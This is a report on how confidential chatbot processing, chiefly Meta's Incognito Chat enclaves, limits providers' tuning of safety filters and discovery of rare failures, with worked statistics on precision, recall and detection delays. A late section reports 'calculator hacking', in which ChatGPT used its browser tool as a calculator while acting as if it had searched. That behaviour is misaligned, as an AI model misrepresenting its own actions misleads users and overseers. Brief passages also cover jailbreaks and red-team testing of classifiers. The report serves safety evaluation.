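# Safety calibration of chatbots without access to conversations: costs and substitutes

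## What can a provider still see when a chatbot runs confidentially?

Companies that run chatbots usually store what people type and what the chatbot answers. For safety, among other purposes, staff and software search these logs for harmful requests that got past the filters, harmless requests that the filters blocked, and uses that nobody had planned for. Confidential processing prevents such searches by running the chatbot so that the provider's staff and ordinary systems cannot read the conversation, although the provider's own machines produce the answers. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, at first for summarising WhatsApp messages and suggesting wording, and in May 2026 extended it to whole conversations with its assistant under the name Incognito Chat.

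Christakis and Swire (2026) write in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that safety calibration, edge-case detection and prompt-pattern analysis "become harder when that data is not directly accessible", and that some improvements will be "slower and less precise". They spend two sentences on the point, in a paper mostly about law and encryption policy. They give no measurements, cite no filter that got worse, and don't define the three practices. They also posted the paper soon after Meta's announcement, without outside review. Their claim is therefore an informed expectation. It is very likely right about the direction, since a provider that loses its best evidence can hardly become more accurate, but it leaves open whether the loss is merely inconvenient or dangerous.

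The three practices need defining before anyone can estimate what they lose.

Safety calibration means adjusting filters, refusals and thresholds until they behave as intended in real use. Suppose a filter blocks questions about overdoses, and the provider's logs show that most blocked messages come from parents asking how much paracetamol a toddler can have. The provider can loosen the filter for that kind of question, then read the next week's logs to check that nothing dangerous got through.

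Edge-case detection means finding rare or new conversations that existing rules and tests handle badly. A chatbot might approve a recipe for garlic kept in oil at room temperature, which can cause botulism, because the test writers hadn't thought about food preservation. Someone who reads enough logs may find the mistake.

In prompt-pattern analysis, a provider looks for regularities across many prompts. If three hundred accounts ask in one week for the same polite text message about a missed parcel, each with a different link, they look like a fraud ring, even though any one of the requests would seem ordinary.

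These practices require different kinds of information. Calibration requires aggregate data on how often a filter fired and how often it was right. Edge-case detection requires the text of conversations, sometimes only one. Prompt-pattern analysis requires a way to tell which conversations are related. A system can withhold any of these and still supply the others, so it matters exactly which of them Meta's design supplies.

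### One message through Incognito Chat

In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), the launch statement for Incognito Chat, Meta promised that no one, "not even Meta", can read these conversations, and that it does not save them. The promise relies on Private Processing, which Meta introduced in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The fullest description of the system is a technical white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which Meta last revised on 20 October 2026.

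Software decrypts and answers the conversation inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of the server also called a trusted execution environment. Meta's enclave is a virtual machine whose memory an AMD processor encrypts with a key that the software running the host server cannot obtain. The Nvidia chips that run the language model have a matching protected mode. According to Christakis and Swire, Apple's Private Cloud Compute follows essentially the same pattern: the model runs in protected hardware, the hardware provides evidence of which code is running, and the operator has no access to readable text.

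Before sending a question in an Incognito Chat, the phone obtains an anonymous credential from Meta. This token proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose. Meta signs the token in a scrambled ("blinded") form, so it cannot recognise the token when the phone uses it. Each token works a limited number of times, and each phone can get only so many a day, so Meta can stop one phone from flooding the service without keeping a list of who uses it.

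The phone then contacts Meta through a relay, a server run by the content-delivery company Fastly that hides the phone's network address from Meta. Fastly can see the address but cannot decrypt the request. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer of encryption, checks the credential and picks a machine without receiving the address. This separation holds only as long as the two companies do not combine their data. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) noted in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, an audit of the summarisation service by the security firm NCC Group, that Fastly's contractual obligations are to Meta and not to WhatsApp's users.

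For some features, once the gateway has picked a machine, the encrypted messages bypass the relay and travel directly over Meta's network, and Meta acknowledges that it may then see the user's address. The white paper does not specify which route Incognito Chat takes.

The next step is attestation, a signed proof from the hardware of which code is running in the enclave. A security processor inside the AMD chip signs a report containing a fingerprint of the software and a random number the phone has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key. It also checks that the fingerprint is signed by Cloudflare, another internet infrastructure company, which keeps an append-only log of the software versions Meta has registered. If either check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending the question. Attestation identifies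 the code, but outside researchers have to inspect the code to determine whether it is any good.

The phone sends the question only at this point, encrypted with a key that only the phone and the enclave hold. A coordinating program decrypts the question and passes it to the language model, and to any classifiers that check it for harm, over connections that go through the same attestation. The answer returns to the phone encrypted.

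The enclave's programs don't save conversations to lasting storage or carry anything over from one request to the next, so the phone has to resend the whole history with every turn. Meta has also turned off the persistent cache that language-model servers usually use to avoid repeating work. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reported that, on the phone, closing the app or locking the screen ends the session and removes its context.

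Because the system is stateless, software inside the enclave can read the full text of one conversation but has no access to the user's earlier conversations or to anyone else's. Even a perfect classifier in the enclave would therefore miss the parcel fraud described above, because it would process each of the three hundred requests separately. Meta's staff couldn't see the pattern either, because the conversations are encrypted.

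### What leaves the enclave

A service of this size still needs maintenance, and engineers cannot fix what they cannot observe. Meta has disabled the usual means of logging in to a running machine and looking around. In their place the October 2026 white paper sets out a short list of things that may leave:

- **Approved log lines.** The team in charge of each service draws up a list of message patterns that contain no user data, and a filter exports only the lines that match. The filter is part of the attested software, so changing it means registering a new version. The complete, unfiltered log stays inside the enclave.
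- **Numeric counters.** These are running totals, such as the number of requests or errors, which a monitoring program outside the enclave collects at intervals. Meta exports them without further filtering, on the grounds that they hold only numbers, after a review by the teams that define them.
- **Redacted error records.** A typical record has fixed fields: a request number, the operation, the class of error, and a trace of where in the code the fault occurred, with sensitive data cut out.
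- **Machine health.** This covers processor and memory use for the machine as a whole, disk space, temperature and power draw, plus limited diagnostics after a crash.
- **Web search queries.** When the assistant needs current information, a model in the enclave writes a query and sends it out in plain text, through Meta's systems, to a search engine.

Search queries are the only routine export that contains anything of what the user asked. Meta caps them at 100 characters each and five per prompt, so at most 500 characters can leave for any one prompt. The queries have no identity attached, and users can turn the search function off. The white paper describes no safety use for them, but a provider could in principle watch them for a sudden surge of interest in a dangerous subject. They would be a poor sample because a model has rewritten them to carry as little information as possible, and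 because they lean towards news and sports scores, which the assistant has to look up.

Everything else on the list concerns the condition of the software. A provider can learn from an error record that a filter crashed, but not that a working filter blocked a worried parent.

Prompts, answers and the operating system's logs may not leave the confidential environment. Meta says it also designed the system so that the company cannot observe information "that could enable inference about the output of any classification models used". The white paper's example is the size of the traffic between the coordinating program and a classifier. If a "harmful" verdict set off a longer exchange than a "harmless" one, someone watching the encrypted traffic could infer the verdict without decrypting anything. The design aims to prevent this.

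Meta's white paper does not mention a refusal counter, and the only service counters it gives as examples are request and error counts. Counting refusals looks technically easy, since a total is a number and numbers pass without filtering. The obstacle is the rule about classifier outputs. If a machine handles only one request in a minute, a total that rises by one reveals the verdict on that request. A total over a million requests would reveal almost nothing about any of them, but the white paper does not address that case. Until Meta publishes something more specific, it is safest to assume that it does not receive refusal counts.

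Meta can send data into the enclave more freely than it can get data out. The white paper lists "thresholds for integrity checks" among the components that Meta registers and loads into the enclave. Meta usually calls its work against harmful content "integrity", so these are presumably the settings of its safety filters. If so, Meta can tighten or loosen a filter in Incognito Chat whenever it likes. But calibration also requires checking the results of each change, which Meta can't do.

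Information can also leak to the provider from outside the enclave. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to produce, found that the phone app could copy the body of a reply into Meta's ordinary logs if the reply carried an error code or was malformed. Meta's specification allowed it to keep such records for 30 or 90 days, depending on their type. Trail of Bits rated the problem as low in severity, and Meta left it unresolved, citing code review and its policy of collecting little data.

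The team also noted that Meta collects device type, country code and message counts from WhatsApp users, which an insider might combine with the timing of requests to identify someone. The length of the encrypted replies also varied with the text inside them. Refusals tend to be short, so reply length could in principle hint at how often the assistant declines, though a provider that used it that way would be breaking its own rule. These leaks are unintended engineering flaws that should be fixed, and none of them could replace logs.

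The one deliberate exception is that a user who reports a bad answer chooses to send that exchange to Meta in readable form.

### Five degrees of access

Sealed enclaves are the most restrictive arrangement. Most chatbot use happens under looser ones, several of which are also called private. The table shows what a provider can see under each.

| Arrangement | Who can read the conversation | For how long | Can conversations be linked? |
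|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs | The provider's authorised staff and its analysis systems | As long as the provider's policy allows | Yes, within an account and across accounts |
| Restricted retention | The same staff and systems | A fixed window, such as up to 30 days for OpenAI's temporary chats | Yes, within the window |
| Zero data retention | The provider's systems, while they process the request | Until the request is finished | Not by content afterwards; account records still show who sent how many requests |
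| Logs held by the customer | The customer; the provider's systems during processing, and its staff if the customer shares the logs | As long as the customer chooses | By the customer among its own users; by the provider only if customers share their logs |
| Sealed enclave | Only the attested software | Until the request is finished | Not by the provider, as long as the anonymous routing holds |

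Restricted retention does the least damage to safety work. Christakis and Swire point out that in OpenAI's temporary chats the provider still receives readable text, can moderate it, and can keep it for a limited time for safety purposes. But older conversations are no longer available, so an analyst who discovers a fraud ring in June cannot go back to see how it began in March.

Zero data retention is a contractual promise to delete prompts and answers once a request has been processed. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer it to business customers. The text is gone within moments, as it is in an enclave, but the provider's ordinary systems still handle it in readable form. If the contract permits, the provider can run a filter on the text and count how often the filter fires, by customer and by week, without storing any of it. These counts supply a good part of what calibration needs. The same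 filter can run in Meta's enclave, but the white paper does not provide for such counts.

When the customer holds the logs, the evidence still exists, but the provider can't see it directly. A bank whose staff use a chatbot can study its own employees' conversations in as much detail as it likes, but it has little reason to look for patterns that matter to other companies, and no way to find them. The provider does have a reason to look for those patterns, but it has to ask its customers for the evidence.

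An enclave is also a technical barrier, whereas zero data retention is a promise. A change of policy, a court order or a debugging tool left on by mistake could each break that promise, and the customer would probably not notice. Meta can still alter what its enclave exports, but phones accept only software that Cloudflare has logged, so the alteration leaves a public trace. Hess and colleagues applied a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may be present as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually.

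Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits tested WhatsApp's private inference system in February 2025, more than a year before Incognito Chat, and found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Meta fully fixed six of those eight and partly fixed the other two, though Christakis and Swire wrote that it had remedied all eight. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* attributes the flaws to Meta's implementation, not to the idea of an enclave. One flaw would have let an insider add code that copied out every message while the attestation still appeared valid.

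One of the two partial fixes concerns the public trace. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's software from source code and compare the result with what Meta runs, so they have to look for hidden behaviour in finished programs, which is much harder. The models and their standing instructions are not public. In May 2026, according to TechRepublic, the security firm Secorizon reported that it had examined 40 sections of the log and found 30 still at their first entry and 10 never started. This casts doubt on whether the outside check was working at the time, but it is not evidence that Meta was reading anyone's chats.

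Physical attack is the other weak point. Meta concedes that the memory on its Nvidia chips is unencrypted, as are the links between chips when a model needs more than one, and it relies on both being hard to tap. Trail of Bits did not attempt physical attacks or review the log filter. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group did examine logging. In 115 person-days of work, mostly reading source code, they found no user data that remained after its request ended.

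Both audits covered message summarisation, a simpler service than open-ended chat, and looked for ways Meta might see too much. Neither team's task included checking whether Meta sees enough to keep the assistant safe.

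## How are safety filters tuned on real conversations, and what is lost without them?

Providers that can read conversations tune their safety filters in a loop. At the centre of it is a safety classifier, a model that scores prompts or answers for harm. The provider sets a threshold, and the classifier flags whatever scores above it. A flag may block the message or only mark it for later attention. One turn of the loop has five steps:

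1. The classifier scores live traffic, and the provider stores the conversations along with their scores.
2. Reviewers, who may be people or language models working from a written policy, label a sample as harmful or harmless.
3. Engineers add the labelled conversations to the training data and retrain the classifier, so that it learns from its mistakes.
4. They reset the threshold, using the labels to work out how many harmless conversations each setting would catch along with the harmful ones.
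5. The new version runs silently beside the old one, scoring the same traffic but blocking nothing. If its flags look better, it takes over.

The last step, which engineers call shadow deployment, can happen inside an enclave, and so can the scoring. Confidential processing stops the review step, because reviewers need to read the text. Retraining and threshold-setting both depend on what the reviewers find.

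Harmful conversations are rare, so much of the skill in tuning a filter is choosing what to review. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made that choice for an early moderation classifier. In one sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, 2,000 randomly chosen prompts would include, on average, less than one about self-harm.

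OpenAI therefore took a large random sample of production data, masked personal details, and scored it with its current classifier. The team then picked some texts at random, to keep the training data close to real traffic, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. To test this method, they trained two classifiers on the same 6,000 labelled public examples, then used random picking for one and targeted picking for the other. In each of three rounds, a classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained it. With random picking, 0.09% of the labelled texts involved self-harm, or about two per batch, compared with 1.85%, or 37 per batch, with targeted picking. The classifier trained on the targeted batches improved more in every category. OpenAI now has a related tool called LASER, which combines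 simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluations.

Reviewers read only 2,000 texts a round, but the method needed a pool of half a million to choose from. The texts also had to remain available afterwards, because labels are often wrong. Markov and colleagues periodically split their training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged texts where the model disagreed with the label and audited a portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, they relabelled all the flagged texts. A provider that received only labels from a sealed system could not make this check.

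### Recall, false positives and precision

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that a filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful.

A filter can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. (The numbers are invented, though one in 10,000 is not far below the rates that Markov and colleagues found for hateful threats.) A filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 900 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags would be correct.

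Suppose the provider measured the 0.1% false positive rate on test conversations, and real conversations are messier. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), people bring up violence with ChatGPT because they are asking about the news, writing fiction, studying history, or frightened. If such conversations raise the rate to 0.3%, the filter produces 30,000 false alarms a day and its precision falls to 3%.

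A provider with readable logs would notice this within a day or so, by reviewing flags. A provider that receives only a daily total would see the flag rate rise from 0.11% to 0.31% of conversations and would not know why. The flag rate depends on three things:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Prevalence here means the share of conversations that are harmful. Many explanations fit because only one quantity is known and three are unknown. For example, the same rise would occur if the filter worked as before and harmful conversations became 23 times as common.

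| | Ordinary day | More false alarms | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 23,200 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Right flags | 900 | 900 | 20,900 |
| Wrong flags | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Flag rate | 0.11% | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| Precision | 8% | 3% | 68% |

The two explanations call for opposite responses. If false alarms have tripled, the provider should loosen the filter, and if harm has multiplied, it should probably tighten it. Someone who read twenty flags could tell which had happened, because they would find perhaps one real harm in the first case and about fourteen in the second. Measuring precision properly takes more reading. Reviewing about 730 flags would pin down the ordinary day's 8% to within two percentage points, at 95% confidence. One reviewer could do that in a few days if the conversations are short, which is little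 effort for such valuable information.

Reviewing flagged conversations shows which flags were right, which is enough to work out the false positive rate but not recall. If 900 flags were right, recall could be 90%, with 1,000 harmful conversations in total, or 10%, with 9,000. To find out, someone has to review conversations that the filter did not flag. In the example, 100 of the almost 10 million unflagged conversations are harmful, so a reviewer reading at random would read about 100,000 for each harmful one found. Few providers can do that even with complete logs, so for many harms, recall was already poorly known before anybody proposed sealing the conversations.

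*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, from users who had agreed to share them for research. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and a conversation was flagged if three of the four checks found them. Clinicians reviewed a random 600 conversations without knowing the model's results and found six with such signs. The model had flagged all six, plus five harmless ones, giving a precision of 55% and a false positive rate of 0.8%. Its recall was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

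That precision also depends on how common risky conversations are. Risk appeared in 1% of Ash's conversations, a hundred times the rate of harm in the worked example, where one conversation in 10,000 was harmful. At that lower rate, the same judge would have a precision of about 1%, even with perfect recall. A provider therefore can't take a precision figure from a specialised service, where customers may be willing to share logs, and apply it to a general chatbot.

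The Ash team also changed a threshold midway. For September 2025 they sent clinicians every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once in four readings and that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. There were 276, of which 231 were false alarms, and the clinicians couldn't sustain that volume. For December the team required three flags in four. This sent the clinicians 68 conversations, of which 35 were real, raising the precision of the review queue from 16% to 51%. The September data also gave the team some idea of what the stricter rule might miss. Among 318 conversations with only one or two flags, the earlier process had found none in which a user at risk went without crisis resources. A provider with only the counts would have known that the queue shrank, but not whether the conversations it lost were false alarms or involved people in danger.

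### Training a classifier without production data

Markov and colleagues came closest to measuring what a classifier loses when its developers have no production conversations. They trained one version on about 90,000 public texts, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic texts, and a third on all of those plus 60,000 labelled production texts. They tested all three on production traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only when precision stays high as recall rises.

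| Category | Public texts | With synthetic texts added | With production texts added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

The striking result for self-harm is probably an unfair test of synthetic data. The team had curated the synthetic texts to fix known weaknesses, and the templates it describes concern hateful insults, so there is little reason to expect them to help much with self-harm. For hate, which is a better comparison, the synthetic texts added 0.13. A slightly smaller number of production texts then added 0.29, even though less room for improvement remained.

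Markov and colleagues blamed the difference between public and production text. OpenAI's customers sent long prompts, often with worked examples, while the public datasets were mostly short passages from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter. An early version of the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because so many of its hateful examples were tweets.

The team recovered some of the loss without human reviewers, though software still had to process production text. They added 100,000 unlabelled production texts and trained the classifier to ignore features that distinguished them from public ones. This raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28.

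All of this dates from 2022, when synthetic examples came from hand-written templates and GPT-3. Newer models write much better examples, and Anthropic has used such examples to build strong classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. A language model wrote conversations to match each entry, and the team produced more by translating these, rephrasing them and putting them into known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They got extra harmless examples from outside contractors, not from real users' conversations. The resulting filter guarded against requests about chemical weapons. With it, the chatbot refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in a test set, compared with 14% without it.

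Synthetic data can be more valuable than real logs. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes a classifier for risks to young users, trained on both real chat logs and synthetic conversations. Leaving out the synthetic conversations cut its recall from 0.89 to 0.67, possibly because real logs contain few examples of the rarer risks. A provider without logs can therefore still train a classifier to recognize many harms. The 2022 figures are the best direct measurement of what is lost by training without real logs, but they probably overstate the loss for a classifier built today.

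### Setting the threshold

Harmless conversations are harder to invent than harmful ones because there are so many more kinds of them. Anthropic's first constitutional classifier, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately favoured security over convenience in this prototype, but no company could sell a chatbot that refused so often.

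They repaired it by writing a much longer list of harmless topics, varying the synthetic data further, and choosing new thresholds. They chose the thresholds using two public datasets. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, and WildChat contains a million real conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, published with the users' consent. They searched for the settings that stopped the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on WildChat's longer conversations, with looser limits elsewhere.

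Anthropic then checked the chemical-weapons version of the filter on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A version for the prototype's wider range of weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. Public conversations had been enough to bring the threshold into a workable range, but Anthropic needed its own traffic to confirm that.

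In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and their co-authors (2026) show what can happen when a filter is tuned without even public conversations. Their detector pairs a user's messages with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. For harmful requests, these changes tend to follow a recognisable direction. They chose the threshold that best separated 537 human-written jailbreaks from 183 harmless conversations that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about topics such as cooking and travel. At that threshold, the detector flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of 2,000 conversations from WildChat.

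That result comes from a small research detector, and the comparison is imperfect. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two user turns, whereas the team had matched the WildChat sample to the longer jailbreaks. The WildChat sample also contained a few real jailbreak attempts, which the detector was right to flag. There is little reason to expect a commercial filter to make errors on this scale. Still, polite conversations about cooking are a poor guide to what people type, and here the team could fix the problem with WildChat, which is free to download, without access to private logs.

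The most useful figures for a provider in Meta's position come from Anthropic's next generation of filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The public conversations had overstated refusals by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. (A third system refused 0.036%, but it used two classifiers in sequence and the team had calibrated only the second to the 0.1% target, so it is harder to compare.)

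Users don't complain about an error in this direction, so it is easy to miss. It means Anthropic could have set stricter thresholds and still kept refusals at 0.1%. The filters may have let through some harmful requests that better-calibrated ones would have stopped, although Cunningham and colleagues did not measure how many.

The team's final system combines a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, with a larger classifier that checks whatever the probe marks as suspicious. Anthropic ran it in shadow deployment on live traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Nobody has to read a conversation to produce that number, so a sealed system could also report it if its operator released such totals. The false positive rate can be at most about 0.05%, because wrong flags can't outnumber all flags.

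Precision, the share of flags that were correct, is still unknown. If one query in 10,000 was a real attempt to get help with a weapon, up to a fifth of the flags could have been correct, but if it was one in a million, at most one flag in 500 was. Cunningham and colleagues report no precision on production traffic, so although the provider had access to the text, the published evidence is the kind of count that an enclave could export.

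To test recall, paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. That kind of testing needs no user logs. Under confidential processing, a filter against weapons requests therefore loses the review of real flags but can keep most of its tuning loop: synthetic conversations for training, public ones for the threshold, hired attackers for recall, and a simple total for the shadow run.

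Self-harm filters depend more on real conversations, because hired testers can imitate someone who wants nerve gas better than they can imitate the private language of people in distress. One Ash user had set up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. Ash's safety classifier missed later messages written in the code because they contained nothing explicit, though the chatbot understood them and offered crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues also ran standard tests of blatantly unsafe requests. Ash and the general-purpose models all scored close to 100%, too high for the tests to distinguish a good system from a slightly worse one. The audit of real conversations, however, found three cases in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources.

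In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) found that probes for detecting misuse failed to generalise when production inputs differed from the training data, above all when the inputs were much longer. New designs solved the problem of length, but reliable performance also required more varied training data. A provider could detect a change in length by counting the words in each conversation, without reading any of them, but this count would not reveal a change in what people mean by their words.

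### A tuned filter after the logs stop

These experiments compare filters built with different data. Moving users to a sealed service would instead take a well-tuned filter and cut off its logs. No published study seems to have tracked a filter's accuracy over the year after such a change, so the size of the loss has to be inferred.

A provider that also runs a chatbot whose conversations it can read can tune the filter on those conversations and load the result into the sealed chatbot's enclave. This works less well if people use the two services differently, and they probably do. Someone who picks a private mode may want to ask about an illness, an affair or trouble with the police, and harmless questions about these subjects look more like harmful ones than requests for recipes do. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% on the readable service could easily have a rate of 0.3% on the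 private one, as in the worked example.

If every service were sealed, the provider would have to rely on public conversations, which become outdated. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that OpenAI's recent models misbehaved on WildChat prompts at rates within about a factor of three, on average, of those in production, even though the prompts were two to three years old. Their errors were far larger for tasks in which the model uses tools. They measured the chatbot's behaviour, not a filter's accuracy, so the result applies only loosely to filters. But Anthropic's factors of 1.4 and 2.6 fall within the same range, and a threefold error is a reasonable guess for a filter that a provider tunes on public chat and never checks.

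The provider would also lose a test now run on new models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified conversations from an earlier model, kept the opening turns, and had the new model write the next reply. This test requires stored conversations, whereas a shadow run needs only live ones.

A threefold error in either direction can hurt users. In the worked example, the filter could refuse innocent requests from 20,000 more people a day. To guard against this, a cautious provider could tune the filter to a false positive rate of 0.03% on public conversations, so that the real rate would probably stay below 0.1%. That would require a higher threshold, which would let more harmful conversations through, and without readable logs the provider would have no direct way to count them.

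## How are rare and new failures found, and how much longer does it take without logs?

A provider can tune a filter only for harms somebody has already thought of. In the earlier example of garlic kept in oil, nobody had thought of botulism, so the chatbot could keep approving the recipe until someone noticed.

Suppose a user does notice, and complains. A provider with logs can open the transcript and read what came before the bad answer, perhaps a request for a home-made present that would keep for a month on a shelf. An engineer searches past conversations for similar requests and finds thirty more with the same mistake, some of them about peppers or mushrooms. A food scientist reads them and works out that the chatbot treats oil as a preservative, when oil keeps out air and so helps the bacterium grow. The team writes a rule about vegetables in oil, trains the next model on it, and turns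 the transcripts into a test for every later model.

Besides following up complaints, reviewers can look for new failures in conversations where two classifiers disagree, or where one gives a middling score to something unlike its training data. They may find a harm that fits no category. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step version of this work, in which the company maps the possible harms, measures them with tests, real conversations and user research, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model, and measures again.

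In a sealed service, a user can still send in the bad exchange, the food scientist can read it, and the team can write a rule and a test. But nobody can search for the other thirty cases. From one transcript, the team can't tell whether the mistake concerns garlic, oil or presents, or whether it happens once a year or a hundred times a day.

The loss is much smaller for a known harm, even a very rare one. If a classifier for nerve-agent requests exists, it can run on every conversation, including inside an enclave. An unknown failure has no such detector, so a person, or a general-purpose model that audits conversations, has to come across a case and identify it as a problem.

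### The wait for a first case

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations. If conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*n* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a provider has to inspect about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, that means about 3 million.

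On a service with 10 million conversations a day, software that inspects all of them gets through 3 million in about 7 hours. A provider with only a 1% sample from volunteers receives 100,000 a day and needs 30 days to reach 3 million. User reports take just as long if there are ten failures a day and 1% of affected users report them, because the provider then receives one report every ten days on average.

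| How common the failure is | All conversations inspected | 1% volunteer sample, or reports from 1% of those affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 43 minutes | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 7 hours | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 days | 300 days |

Finding a failure always takes a hundred times longer without logs, but for common failures that hardly matters. At a rate of one in 10,000, the delay is a working day. At one in 10 million, it is most of a year, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then. The failure also keeps happening until it is found. At one in a million, it happens about 3 times in the 7 hours needed to find it with logs, and about 300 times in the 30 days needed without them.

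In this calculation, volunteered conversations and user reports take equally long to reveal the failure, but volunteered conversations require far more work. Somebody or something has to inspect 3 million of them to find the failure, whereas a report is a single conversation with a complaint attached. Both methods would take longer if the people who share conversations or complain rarely encounter the failure. The evidence on who complains appears later in this report.

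Collecting enough cases to understand a failure can take much longer than finding the first. Suppose the team wants 50 examples before it writes a rule. Thirty days of full logs hold 300 million conversations, about 300 of which contain a one-in-a-million failure, so a good search could produce 50 examples the same day. Reports arriving at one every ten days would take 500 days. Instead of waiting, a provider would surely use a language model to write variations on the first report, but these would depend on the team's guess about what went wrong. If the team thought the problem was garlic, the model would write variations about garlic, and the chatbot's answers about peppers would still be dangerous.

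### Seeing a failure without recognising it

The waits in the table apply only if inspectors recognise every case. If they recognise one in ten, each wait is ten times as long, so 7 hours becomes about 3 days and 30 days becomes 300. If they recognise none, more data doesn't help.

False alarms make failures harder to recognize. Suppose an auditing model catches every one-in-a-million failure but also flags 0.1% of all other conversations. Each day, reviewers would receive ten real cases among 10,000 false alarms. They would have to read about 3,000 flags for a 95% chance of finding a real case. Software can do the first pass in 7 hours, but one person could take weeks to read those flags.

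OpenAI's researchers used a stricter standard in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which replayed old conversations with new models. Before looking at real traffic from GPT-5.4, they specified how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their automated audit to find it. They assumed the audit would recognise any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold was 2.86 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases.

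That standard requires about 20/*p* conversations instead of 3/*p*. Finding a one-in-a-million failure would then take two days with all conversations on a service of this size, and 200 days with a 1% sample. These figures still assume perfect recognition, which is easier to believe with ten chances to notice the failure than with one.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, puts the method's practical lower limit at one failure in 200,000 messages. It adds that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. By the formula above, such a run would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

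Across the releases studied, the team knew of only one significant new misalignment in ChatGPT, which they call calculator hacking: the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Looking back, they found that the audit would have caught this before GPT-5.1's release. This is weak evidence about rare failures, because calculator hacking was common. In GPT-5.4 it occurred in 35 of every 100,000 replies, so about 8,500 replies would have been enough for a 95% chance of seeing it.

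It does show why a user's complaint may not be enough to recognise a failure. Few users would notice that an apparent search was really a calculation, and the graders that labelled misaligned behaviour could read the model's private reasoning, which ordinary users can't see or send in. A subset of conversations was enough, however. The researchers used about 1.3 million from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats and business customers. A company that can read conversations on one of its services but not on another could keep doing this, as long as the failures in the unreadable service also occurred in the readable one.

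A far more common fault at Anthropic still took weeks to track down. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025, which made the answers worse. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first, so a sample of 375 requests would have had a 95% chance of including an affected one. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August and deployed the fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. In the worst hour before the fix, the error affected 16% of requests.

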